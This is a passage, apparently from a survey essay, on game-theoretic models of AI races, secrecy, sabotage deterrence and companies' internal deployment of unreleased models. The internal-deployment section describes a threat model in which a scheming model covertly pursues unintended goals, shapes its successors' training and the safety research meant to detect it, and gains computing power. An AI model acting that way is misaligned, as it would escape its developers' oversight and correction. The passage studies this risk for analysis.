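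A single sentence in the prompt could affect the models' choices more than the game did. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitude to risk, measured with a paid gamble before the race, was almost unrelated to their choices. The models seem to have treated the description as an instruction, so their behaviour in the race is weak evidence of how they would act under a different prompt.

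It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The larger models may do much better, but without the same test, an unusual choice by one of them could be either a strategy or an arithmetic mistake.

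### From volunteers to organisations

The students in the clock game played 45 rounds, and the published averages leave out the first 20. A company faces a particular race only once, so if companies resemble any of these players, they probably resemble the inexperienced ones, who sold too soon. But experience doesn't always teach players to wait longer. In the investment race, players' margins fell further below the most profitable level with practice.

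A large organisation whose board approves a launch date months ahead is closer to the players who committed beforehand than to those who watched a price rise twice a second. If its managers can bring the date forward whenever they hear a rumour about a rival, they again face the pressure of real-time play. The experiments give a reason to expect different launch dates under the two arrangements, but they don't show how large the difference would be for a company.

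The comparisons within each experiment are better evidence than the exact delays. Adding two rivals sharply lowered the value at which people invested, and when players could see sales, the later moves came closer together. Both effects follow from incentives that companies also have, but their size depends on conditions that companies don't face. The players knew the number of rivals, the odds and the payoffs, couldn't talk to each other, and had only a few dollars at stake.

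Players in the clock games and the investment race also saw a rival's move either almost immediately or only after the round ended. Unlike companies, they could not conceal a move for a few months, prove that they had made one, or investigate whether a rival had already moved.

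## 2016–2025: models of an AI race ask whether rivals should know each other's progress

In the patent and publication races, secrecy about progress affected when competitors acted. In a race to build a dangerous technology, it can also affect how careful they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) compares AI races in which teams know nothing about anyone's capability, know only their own, or know everyone's.

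### Trading safety for speed

Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$. The team chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1 - e$ if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. The number $e$ measures the enmity between teams. When $e$ is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If $\mu$ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of capability by skipping precautions.

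Take two teams that know nothing about either capability. Both choose the same $s$, and each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s - (1 - e)s = es$. The cost is the extra risk in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. These balance when

$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{2e},$$

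or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

A team that knows only its own capability $x$ chooses a safety level $s(x)$. Cutting safety by $\varepsilon$ now lets it overtake rivals whose capability is up to $\varepsilon/(1 - s'(x))$ higher, and it would have won anyway with probability $x/\mu$. The balance is

$$es(x) = x\,(1 - s'(x)), \qquad s(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. Capable teams are more careful because they are likely to win without taking risks.

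If both capabilities are public, the weaker team knows the gap $\Delta$ between it and the leader. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, it would have to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win instead, its payoff is $(1 - e)s$. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to $\Delta/e$ without being overtaken. When the teams are equally capable, $\Delta$ is zero and neither takes any precautions.

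Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster. The table follows from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams.

| | $\mu = 0.5$, $e = 0.5$ | $\mu = 2$, $e = 1$ | $\mu = 4$, $e = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Each knows its own | 78% | 33% | 8% |
| Both know both | 67% | 42% | 23% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result by saying that more information means more danger, but they acknowledge the exception in the first column. When enmity and the importance of capability are both low, the race is safer if teams know each other's capability than if each knows only its own.

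When capabilities are private, the winner is careless only if its capability is low, which means that every other team is weak too, but when capabilities are public, there is risk whenever the two best teams are close, however good they are. Doubling $\mu$ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter with private capabilities, but only to slightly more than half with public ones.

For the same reason, extra teams can make a private race safer. With enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 6$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. With $\mu = 1$, the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%. If teams know either no capabilities or all of them, adding teams never makes the race safer.

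### When the better performer may lose

In this race, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. If $k_i$ is a state's capability minus its safety level, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m(k_i - k_j))}.$$

The parameter $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if $m$ is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. The payoffs are the same as before.

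Suppose two states know that they are equally capable. Cutting safety by $\varepsilon$ raises a state's chance of winning by $m\varepsilon/4$, so the balance is now

$$\frac{m}{4}\,es = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{2}{me}.$$

With enmity of 0.9 and $m = 6$, both states choose a safety level of 0.37, and the risk of disaster is 63%. If one state is instead ahead by a full unit of capability and both know it, a numerical solution of their two conditions shows that the leader takes every precaution and still wins about 85% of the time. The laggard chooses a safety level of about 0.30 but seldom wins, so the overall risk is about 10%.

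Publishing capabilities makes close races more dangerous and unequal ones safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger in decisive races and the second in less decisive ones. In their main example, with $\mu = 1.44$ and enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when $m$ is above 6 and safer when it is below. Lower decisiveness reduces risk most in close races with public information, because equal rivals quickly become more careful when cutting corners no longer wins the race. Under private information, much of the risk comes from weak states that can't tell how far behind they are, and they change their behaviour more slowly.

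The harm from openness can be small even in a very decisive race. In the limit where the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas apply again, and for the same example they give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are public or private. If $\mu$ is 2 instead of 1.44, the risk is 38% with public capabilities and 30% with private ones.

Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness is safer early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and secrecy is safer near the end. They cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast the remaining work well, and it put far more money into the race.

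Their other examples are harder to interpret as evidence. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly because it believed it was behind. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This fits a race in which a state that thinks it is weak takes risks, but the number of missiles built doesn't measure carelessness. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed the United States that it was a close second, and the country sped up a satellite programme that it had given low priority. The comparison has only one historical case for each combination of secrecy and capability gap, so it can illustrate the theory but not test it.

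In both models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. Each state has less reason to take care in these races, because its own precautions determine only part of the risk. If the two states' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, the safety level given by the formula falls by 45%.

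### Waiting until the technology is safer

States can also hold back a technology until they understand it. In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that repeatedly choose whether to do so. Each state learns from its own research, whereas the oil companies waited to learn from a neighbour's well.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and moves up a level at random times. In each period, it can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, from the second level on, use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the technology may win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. At the third level, the technology is safe, and the first state to get there can win with certainty. Winning is worth 0 and losing $-e$, while a disaster is worth $-1$ to both states.

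Suppose both states are at the second level. If they wait, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth $-e/2$. Let $\delta$ be the chance that the weaker version causes a disaster, and $p$ the chance that using it ends the race in victory or disaster. A state that tries it once and then returns to waiting expects

$$-\delta - (1 - p)\frac{e}{2},$$

which is better than waiting if $pe > 2\delta$. With enmity of 0.4 and a 2% risk of disaster, an attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of ending the race.

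A state that has fallen behind is less likely to win by waiting, and it barely understands the only version it has. If enmity is high and that version works fairly well, the state takes the risk of using it. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is lower or the early version works badly, the state holds back, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

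In the models with a single choice, knowing that they were equal always made rivals less careful. Here it can restrain them, because if two equal states both wait, each has a fair chance of reaching the safe version first.

Making a technology somewhat safer can also increase the total risk. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity of 0.3, if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state uses the technology while one is ahead. If safety research lowers that chance below about 17%, both states use the most powerful version they have at every stage before the third level.

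### What a single choice of safety leaves out

Armstrong's teams and Emery-Xu's states each choose a safety level once, without seeing their rivals' choices. In duel terms, these moves are silent even when all capabilities are public. The models compare cases that differ in what rivals know about each other's capabilities, but no team or state can see that a rival has chosen a low safety level and respond.

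Armstrong and colleagues describe a gradual process in which each team lowers its precautions in response to the others, but they calculate only its endpoint and mention a dynamic version as a possible refinement. Their formulas therefore can't show whether a team would hold back if it could quickly detect a rival's haste, or how long a secret violation of an agreement would have to last to be worthwhile. The equilibrium they calculate may be far more dangerous than one the teams could sustain by watching each other.

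In Stafford and colleagues' model, states act repeatedly, but they always see each other's knowledge immediately. Their strategies depend only on current knowledge levels, so they cannot punish a rival for earlier actions. The model does not cover hidden progress or late discovery, which need dynamic models with a detection lag.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) still use a single choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) class this model and Armstrong's as static games with once-and-for-all decisions.

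When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend more on speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, a firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win.

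Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain from committing to slower and safer development, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. This works only if competitors know about the commitment and believe it. A commitment that rivals cannot verify may lose much of its effect, as in Bagwell's example of a leader whose choice the follower may misread.

### Secret state projects and the threat of sabotage

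States may care so much about a rival's progress that they would attack its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would try to use superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to dominate the others, because it would know that they would sabotage the project. They would start with means such as cyberattacks and, if necessary, strike data centres.

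Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but sabotage has to happen before a rival's AI project succeeds. The threat of sabotage therefore does not deter a state that expects to finish undetected. Secrecy is also more attractive than it was in the missile race. The Soviet Union wanted to exaggerate its progress, but a state that fears sabotage has a reason to understate it.

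The AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states could not observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively visible, but progress also depends on algorithms, which are not. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also come too fast for anyone to respond, and work might be spread over many sites. Spies sent to check on a project could steal its methods and speed up the race.

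Missing a real project would leave a state exposed, but mistaking an ordinary project for a threat could start a conflict. If real projects are rare, detecting more of them is not enough to prevent such mistakes. Suppose a rival makes a secret attempt in one year out of 20. Intelligence services detect nine out of ten attempts, but also raise a false alarm in one out of ten ordinary years. About two thirds of their alarms would then be false.

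*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of the difficulty and calls for ways to tell destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI. It suggests that AI could eventually help with verification. AI Frontiers replies that those tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer critics of MAIM by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is more useful to ask how to make those threats more stable. This is a good answer to the objection that states would never adopt such a policy, but it does not make their information about rivals more reliable. If states will make threats regardless of what they can see, false alarms become more dangerous.

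## 2025–2026: AI companies use models before rivals can see them

States that wanted to deter each other's secret AI projects would first have to find them. AI companies already face a milder version of this problem, because a competitor may use its best model internally for weeks or months before outsiders hear of it. In the terms of a timing game, starting to use the model is a silent move and releasing it is a noisy one.

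*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The definition also covers small, specialised tools, but the report focuses on the most advanced general models.

### What a company gains before release

An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, but it can help build the next model. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. A model that could do their work might give a company with hundreds of researchers the equivalent of tens of millions. Using such a model could be worth much more than selling access to it, and the company furthest ahead would be best placed to extend its lead.

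In early 2025 this was mostly a forecast, though Google was already using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code. By August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote a large majority of the code it merged into its products and systems. Anthropic also said AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

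That estimate limits how much a head start can be worth for now. If a company used a model for 15 weeks before its rivals had anything similar, and the model less than doubled its unaided research speed, it would gain less than 15 weeks of extra research. The gain is probably much smaller, because the rivals have AI too. If the hidden model made research 20% faster than the rivals' models did, 15 weeks of sole use would be worth three weeks. The gain would compound if those three weeks also helped the company finish its next model sooner.

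### Two dangers inside the company

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first is loss of control. A company might unknowingly automate its research with a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model could then influence the training of its successors, or the safety research meant to detect scheming, while gaining access to more computing power.

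The second is a concentration of power. If automated research led to very fast progress inside one company, that company could build up economic and political power before governments knew there was anything to respond to. Stix and colleagues think this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

Internal models may also run with weaker safeguards than public ones. Researchers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply even with harmful requests, and a model that writes a company's code may need wide access to the company's systems. Stix and colleagues had little public evidence about what companies did and say that much of their account is speculative. Anthropic later took precautions with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour review that the company held before giving staff wide access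 to an early version. Anthropic had never held such a review, and wanted to be sure that the model would not damage its internal systems.

### How long models stay inside

The table's cases from 2022 and 2023 come from Stix and colleagues, and the 2025 case comes from *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025). The later dates come from the companies and press reports.

| Model | Company had it by | What outsiders saw | Time between |
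|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model "as capable as ChatGPT" | May 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 6 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | About September 2022 | Release, March 2023 | 6 months |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, a speech model | Late 2022 | OpenAI made it public, early 2024 | Over a year |
| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | August 2025 | Result known, release months away | Unknown |
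| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | General release of a similar model, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | 15 July 2026 | Disclosure, 14 August 2026; no release planned | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI's internal mathematics model | 6 October 2026 | Still unreleased, 24 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |
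| Research version of Claude | 15 November 2026 | Proof announced, 20 November 2026 | At least 5 days |

These gaps measure different things, so they do not show a trend. The first relies on an employee's recollection and ends with a rival's release. Several are minimums, because the company may have had the model for much longer. The table also leaves out any model that a company has kept secret, and those could have the longest gaps. In May 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published a report that Wiblin (2026) calls the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them, before outsiders know they exist.

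The number of weeks a model stays hidden is also a poor guide to how far ahead it is. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them testing how well a model writes exploits, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. A rival that estimated Anthropic's hacking ability by extrapolating from public models would therefore have underestimated it by about seven months during the six weeks before the announcement.

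Even the release in June did not make that ability public. The new model, Fable 5, has filters that detect requests about hacking and pass them to an older model. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about as well as the older model on cyber tasks. The gap for this ability lasted longer than 15 weeks.

Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2 at all. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release. Scores discussed in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggest that Model 2 is only about a month of progress ahead on Anthropic's general index. Its lead appears much larger at the work that helps Anthropic most. On a test of how well models can substitute for the company's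 researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had announced.

The mathematical results of late 2026 also came from models that the public could not use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, presented a broad range of results from what the company called an internal frontier model. Later that month, OpenAI published further results in mathematics and physics, and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard some logic problems are (Moon, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with an unreleased version of Claude.

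### Staff who want some models to stay inside

Some employees think the gap should become permanent. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

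OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It also said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how widely their colleagues share these views. But Anthropic's reply identifies a weakness in the proposal. Withholding a model prevents outsiders from misusing it, but both dangers that Stix and colleagues describe arise inside the company and might grow if it never released its best models. Some of Mills's sources suggest that companies compromise by selling products built on these models for science, mathematics and business without offering the models themselves. Rivals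 would then see some of what a hidden model could do, but could not test it freely.

### What rivals can still see

Internal use is only partly silent, because companies reveal a good deal about it. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a published risk report. In November 2026, OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence* included its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they have not seen. Rivals cannot reproduce the figures, because OpenAI tested the models on its own code, but they can see how quickly the figures are improving.

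A mathematical proof is especially good evidence of a model's ability because anyone with enough expertise can check it. Rivals may overlook a hidden model, but a correct proof can't lead them to believe in an ability that doesn't exist. In the variant of Bagwell's game where the follower sometimes misses a move but never sees a false one, this kind of evidence preserved most of the first mover's advantage. A proof still reveals little about when the company began using the model, how much computing power the model needed, or whether it is equally good at AI research.

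Companies also reveal information unintentionally. Delaney and Acharya report that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers designed models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Mills, unreleased models were also behind the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic that OpenAI had quarantined the internal research model at the centre of its incident and postponed its largest planned training run until it had checked its safeguards. The incident thus exposed a hidden model and a delay in training that rivals might otherwise have missed.

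Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them, but their new employer may learn about last year's methods rather than this month's model. Large purchases of chips and electricity are hard to hide, so rivals can use them to estimate how much a company could train, but they can't tell from these purchases what it has trained.

### Reasons to stay silent

Companies most often cite safety as their reason for holding back a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, although Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to withhold it. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out that the model had critical hacking ability.

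Another reason to keep a model internal is that competitors can study a released model, imitate it by training their own models on its answers, and use it for their own research. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would sell its rivals a tool that speeds up AI development. Stix and colleagues write that secrecy might slow a race for a while, since a company that doesn't know it has fallen behind has less reason to hurry.

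Outsiders often can't tell why a company withholds a model. As thezvi notes, Anthropic may have kept Model 2 internal because it is too specialised to sell, is dangerous or would help others catch up. A company that withholds a model for commercial reasons can also present the decision as caution.

A third reason is to give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which an AI company commits to a release plan, and then a defender and an attacker race to patch or exploit software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install only gradually. Each player takes one action per round, and better models make most actions more likely to succeed.

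This example uses invented success rates to show how the order of access matters. Shipping always takes one round, and every other step succeeds with probability 1/4 per round with the old model. The new model raises this to 1/2 for every step except testing, which still needs slow checks. A step that succeeds with probability $p$ per round takes $1/p$ rounds on average, so with the old model the attacker needs an average of $4 + 4 = 8$ rounds and the defender needs $4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13$.

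| Who has the new model | Rounds until an exploit works | Rounds until a patch ships | Attacker's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Both sides | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Defender only | 8 | 9 | 1 |

In this example, giving both sides the new model speeds up both but leaves the attacker just as far ahead. Landolt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the full model, where defenders gain from having a better model than attackers but may gain nothing, or even lose, when both improve equally. A long delay costs the company money, so it does best to give defenders access for a limited period and then release the model. The numbers behind this result are weak evidence because the capability estimates came from language models standing in for a panel of experts. The result also requires that attackers have no comparable model, so it fails if they steal one or another company releases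 one.

Anthropic followed this kind of plan with Mythos Preview, which it offered to organisations that maintain important software. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before public release. This argument supports giving defenders early access, but it doesn't support secrecy. If a company keeps the model to itself, defenders gain no time unless the company's own staff find the flaws and report them.

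### Reasons to reveal

The most obvious reason to release a model is revenue. Delaney and Acharya put the cost of training a frontier model at close to $1 billion in 2025, and the company pays it whether or not it sells access. A company that keeps the model internal needs investors, or sales of older models, to cover the cost until the research advantage pays off. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, has chosen to go without that revenue. Its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, so Stix and colleagues infer that it will probably keep all its earlier models internal.

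Investors and recruits can't easily value progress they can't see, so a company has a reason to show them results. It can do this without releasing the model, as with the mathematical announcements. Secrecy can also make hiring harder. Delaney and Acharya warn that the strictest security measures, such as networks cut off from the internet, may put off researchers used to an open culture.

The Riemann proof shows that a company's interests only partly explain when a result is announced. According to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alpöge found the proof late on a Sunday and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. Anthropic listed its shares that Thursday, raising $81 billion, and the announcement came the next day. If Anthropic had wanted the proof to raise the offer price, it would have preferred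 an announcement before the listing, although the rules on what companies may say around a listing could also explain the delay. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) quotes Alpöge calling the timing "horrible" but adding that he could not bear to wait any longer.

Researchers like him face the problem that Bobtcheff and colleagues modelled, in which a rival may publish first and take the credit. Several companies now have models that can solve famous problems, so waiting is risky. A company may want to hide a model, but its staff have strong reasons to publish what they achieved with it.

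Revealing a lead might also discourage rivals. In Reinganum's market, a firm that had adopted early would want to prove it, because its rival would then wait. An AI company that learns it is behind may give up on being first, or it may speed up, as the United States did after Sputnik.

### How well the earlier games fit

Each of the earlier games captures part of the situation.

| Feature of internal deployment | Closest earlier game | Where the match is poor |
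|---|---|---|
| Rivals do not see a company start using a model | Silent duel | Rivals usually find out later |
| Rivals do not know how good the model is | Patent race with secret progress | The model is already useful before release |
| A company gains most while it alone has the technology | Adoption with fixed dates | Using the technology helps to create the next one |
| A release teaches rivals what is possible | Drilling next to a neighbour's plot | Rivals can also use the released model |
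| Companies become ready at different, private times | Clock game | Others can follow quickly only if they have a model ready |

Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race is probably the closest match for an AI company's decision to release a model. Like a patent filing, a release shows everyone what the firm had been improving in secret. But a firm in that race earns nothing from its innovation until it files, whereas an AI company can benefit from its model while it waits, which gives it a stronger reason to delay.

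The silent duel explains why rivals keep to outdated plans, but it is misleading in most other respects. In the duel, a shot uses up a bullet and a hit ends the contest. An AI company whose new model disappoints still has its staff, chips and older models, and can soon try again. Even if the model is excellent, the company's competitors are still in business. A duelist wants to hide a miss, whereas an AI company usually has more reason to hide a success. A duelist's aim also depends only on distance, but using a model in secret may help a company build its next one sooner.

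Duels with continuous firing are a better comparison in one way. Players in these duels learn nothing new from hearing a predictable opponent, and AI companies likewise expect their competitors to have better models than the ones they sell. Secrecy therefore matters most when a hidden model is much better than the trend suggests, as Mythos Preview was.

Because companies deploy one model after another, a rival that doesn't notice one deployment can still find out and respond before the next. It can copy what it learns about the model, speed up its own work or abandon an agreement to go slowly. How much a company gains from a hidden deployment therefore depends heavily on how long its rival takes to discover it.

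## 2026: a race toward disaster when stopping is detected late

A company may find it as hard to tell that a rival has stopped developing stronger models as to tell that it has started using one. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too, though Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, opens with these remarks and works out how quickly firms would have to notice each other's restraint for it to last.

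In the model, two identical firms improve a technology at the same constant speed, and each decides when to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as at least one firm is still developing, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits for good. Its hazard rate depends only on the more advanced technology. Once both firms have stopped, a disaster can no longer strike, and they keep earning from what they have built.

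### The ceiling when firms see each other stop

Let $g(x, y)$ be the proportional rate at which further progress raises a firm's profit when its own technology is at level $x$ and its rival's at level $y$. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the hazard rate when the leading technology is at $x$. A firm whose rival has already stopped can continue a moment longer, which raises all its future profits at the rate $g$ but puts them at risk at the rate $\lambda$. It stops once $\lambda$ is at least as large as $g$. For two firms that are level with each other, this first happens at the lowest $t$ for which

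$$g(t, t) \le \lambda(t).$$

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology past this ceiling. Suppose both firms have reached it and Alice's firm is deciding whether to go on. If it stops, Bob's firm sees that its rival will never advance again, so it stops too. Alice's firm then has a safe profit and a rival that is no further ahead. Alice's firm therefore stops, because going on would not be worth the risk even in the best case, where Bob's firm stays at the ceiling.

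There is also a lower bound on how far the last firm to stop goes, which is the first $t$ at which $g(t, 0) \le \lambda(t)$. A firm would stop there if its rival had made no progress. The bound holds because the model assumes that a more advanced rival never makes a firm's own progress proportionally less valuable.

One of the paper's examples shows how much risk the ceiling allows. Two firms split a market, with shares proportional to $e^x$ and $e^y$, and a firm's progress also raises the value of its product at a rate of 0.3. Then $g$ is 0.3 plus the rival's market share, or 0.8 when the firms are level. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows as $0.2e^{0.4t}$. The table is calculated from these numbers.

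| | Technology level | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Where the firms would agree to stop together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound for any equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

The firms would like to stop together at 1.0 because market share that one takes from the other adds nothing to their joint profit. In the equilibrium *Racing to Ruin* calculates for this case, they stop together at the ceiling.

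Perfect observation therefore limits the race but does not make it safe. If another year of work would double a firm's profits and a disaster would wipe them out, the firm stops only when the chance of disaster in that year reaches about 50%. It ignores the harm a disaster would do to anyone else.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random lag. The news arrives at a constant rate $\omega$, so the average lag is $1/\omega$. The news is always true, but the firm can't tell from it when the rival stopped.

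The effect is easiest to calculate when four numbers describe the whole situation:

- $\alpha$ is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit.
- $\beta$ is the rate at which its rival's progress erodes that profit.
- $\lambda$ is the hazard rate, now constant.
- $r$ is the discount rate.

The hazard rate is higher than $\alpha$, so the firms are at the ceiling from the start. Each would stop immediately if it knew that the other had stopped.

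Measure values in units of current profit. If both firms race until disaster strikes, profit grows at the rate $\alpha - \beta$, while discounting and the hazard reduce its value at the rate $r + \lambda$. Racing on is therefore worth

$$V_R = \frac{1}{r + \lambda - \alpha + \beta}.$$

A firm that stops first, against a rival that races until it hears the news, loses profit at the rate $\beta$ and still faces the hazard. At the rate $\omega$, the rival finds out and stops. From then on the first firm's profit is constant and safe, which makes it worth $1/r$ times its level at that moment. Stopping first is therefore worth

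$$V_S = \frac{1 + \omega/r}{r + \lambda + \beta + \omega}.$$

Setting $V_S$ equal to $V_R$ and solving for $\omega$ gives the threshold rate of detection:

$$\bar\omega = \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda - \alpha + \beta}.$$

If news travels more slowly than this threshold, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium. Both firms stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, because each will stop if it expects the other to. The August revision of *Racing to Ruin* proves that above the threshold, both firms plan to stop at some point in every equilibrium.

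With $r = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is $0.05/0.75$, or 1/15. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average lag is longer than 15 units of time. (These numbers break the paper's condition that $r$ exceed $\alpha - \beta$, but the values above do not depend on it.)

Fifteen units is a very long lag in this example, because a race lasts only one unit on average before disaster. At this threshold, the news has a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. A firm is willing to stop on such poor odds because racing is worth 1.2 times its current profit, while safety is worth 10 times. If the technology is less dangerous, the news must come faster. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the longest tolerable lag falls from 15 units to 7. Higher values of $\alpha$ or $r$ also shorten it, because the firms then gain more from progress or care less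 about a safe future.

### The wait to be second

Even with fast detection, each firm would rather be the second to stop. A firm that races beside a rival that has just stopped, and stops when it hears the news, gets

$$V_W = \frac{1 + \omega/r}{r + \lambda - \alpha + \omega}.$$

This is more than $V_S$ because the firm's own profit grows during the lag instead of shrinking. In the example, if the average lag is 2 units, going second is worth 5.5 and going first is worth 3.2. The result can be a war of attrition over who stops first.

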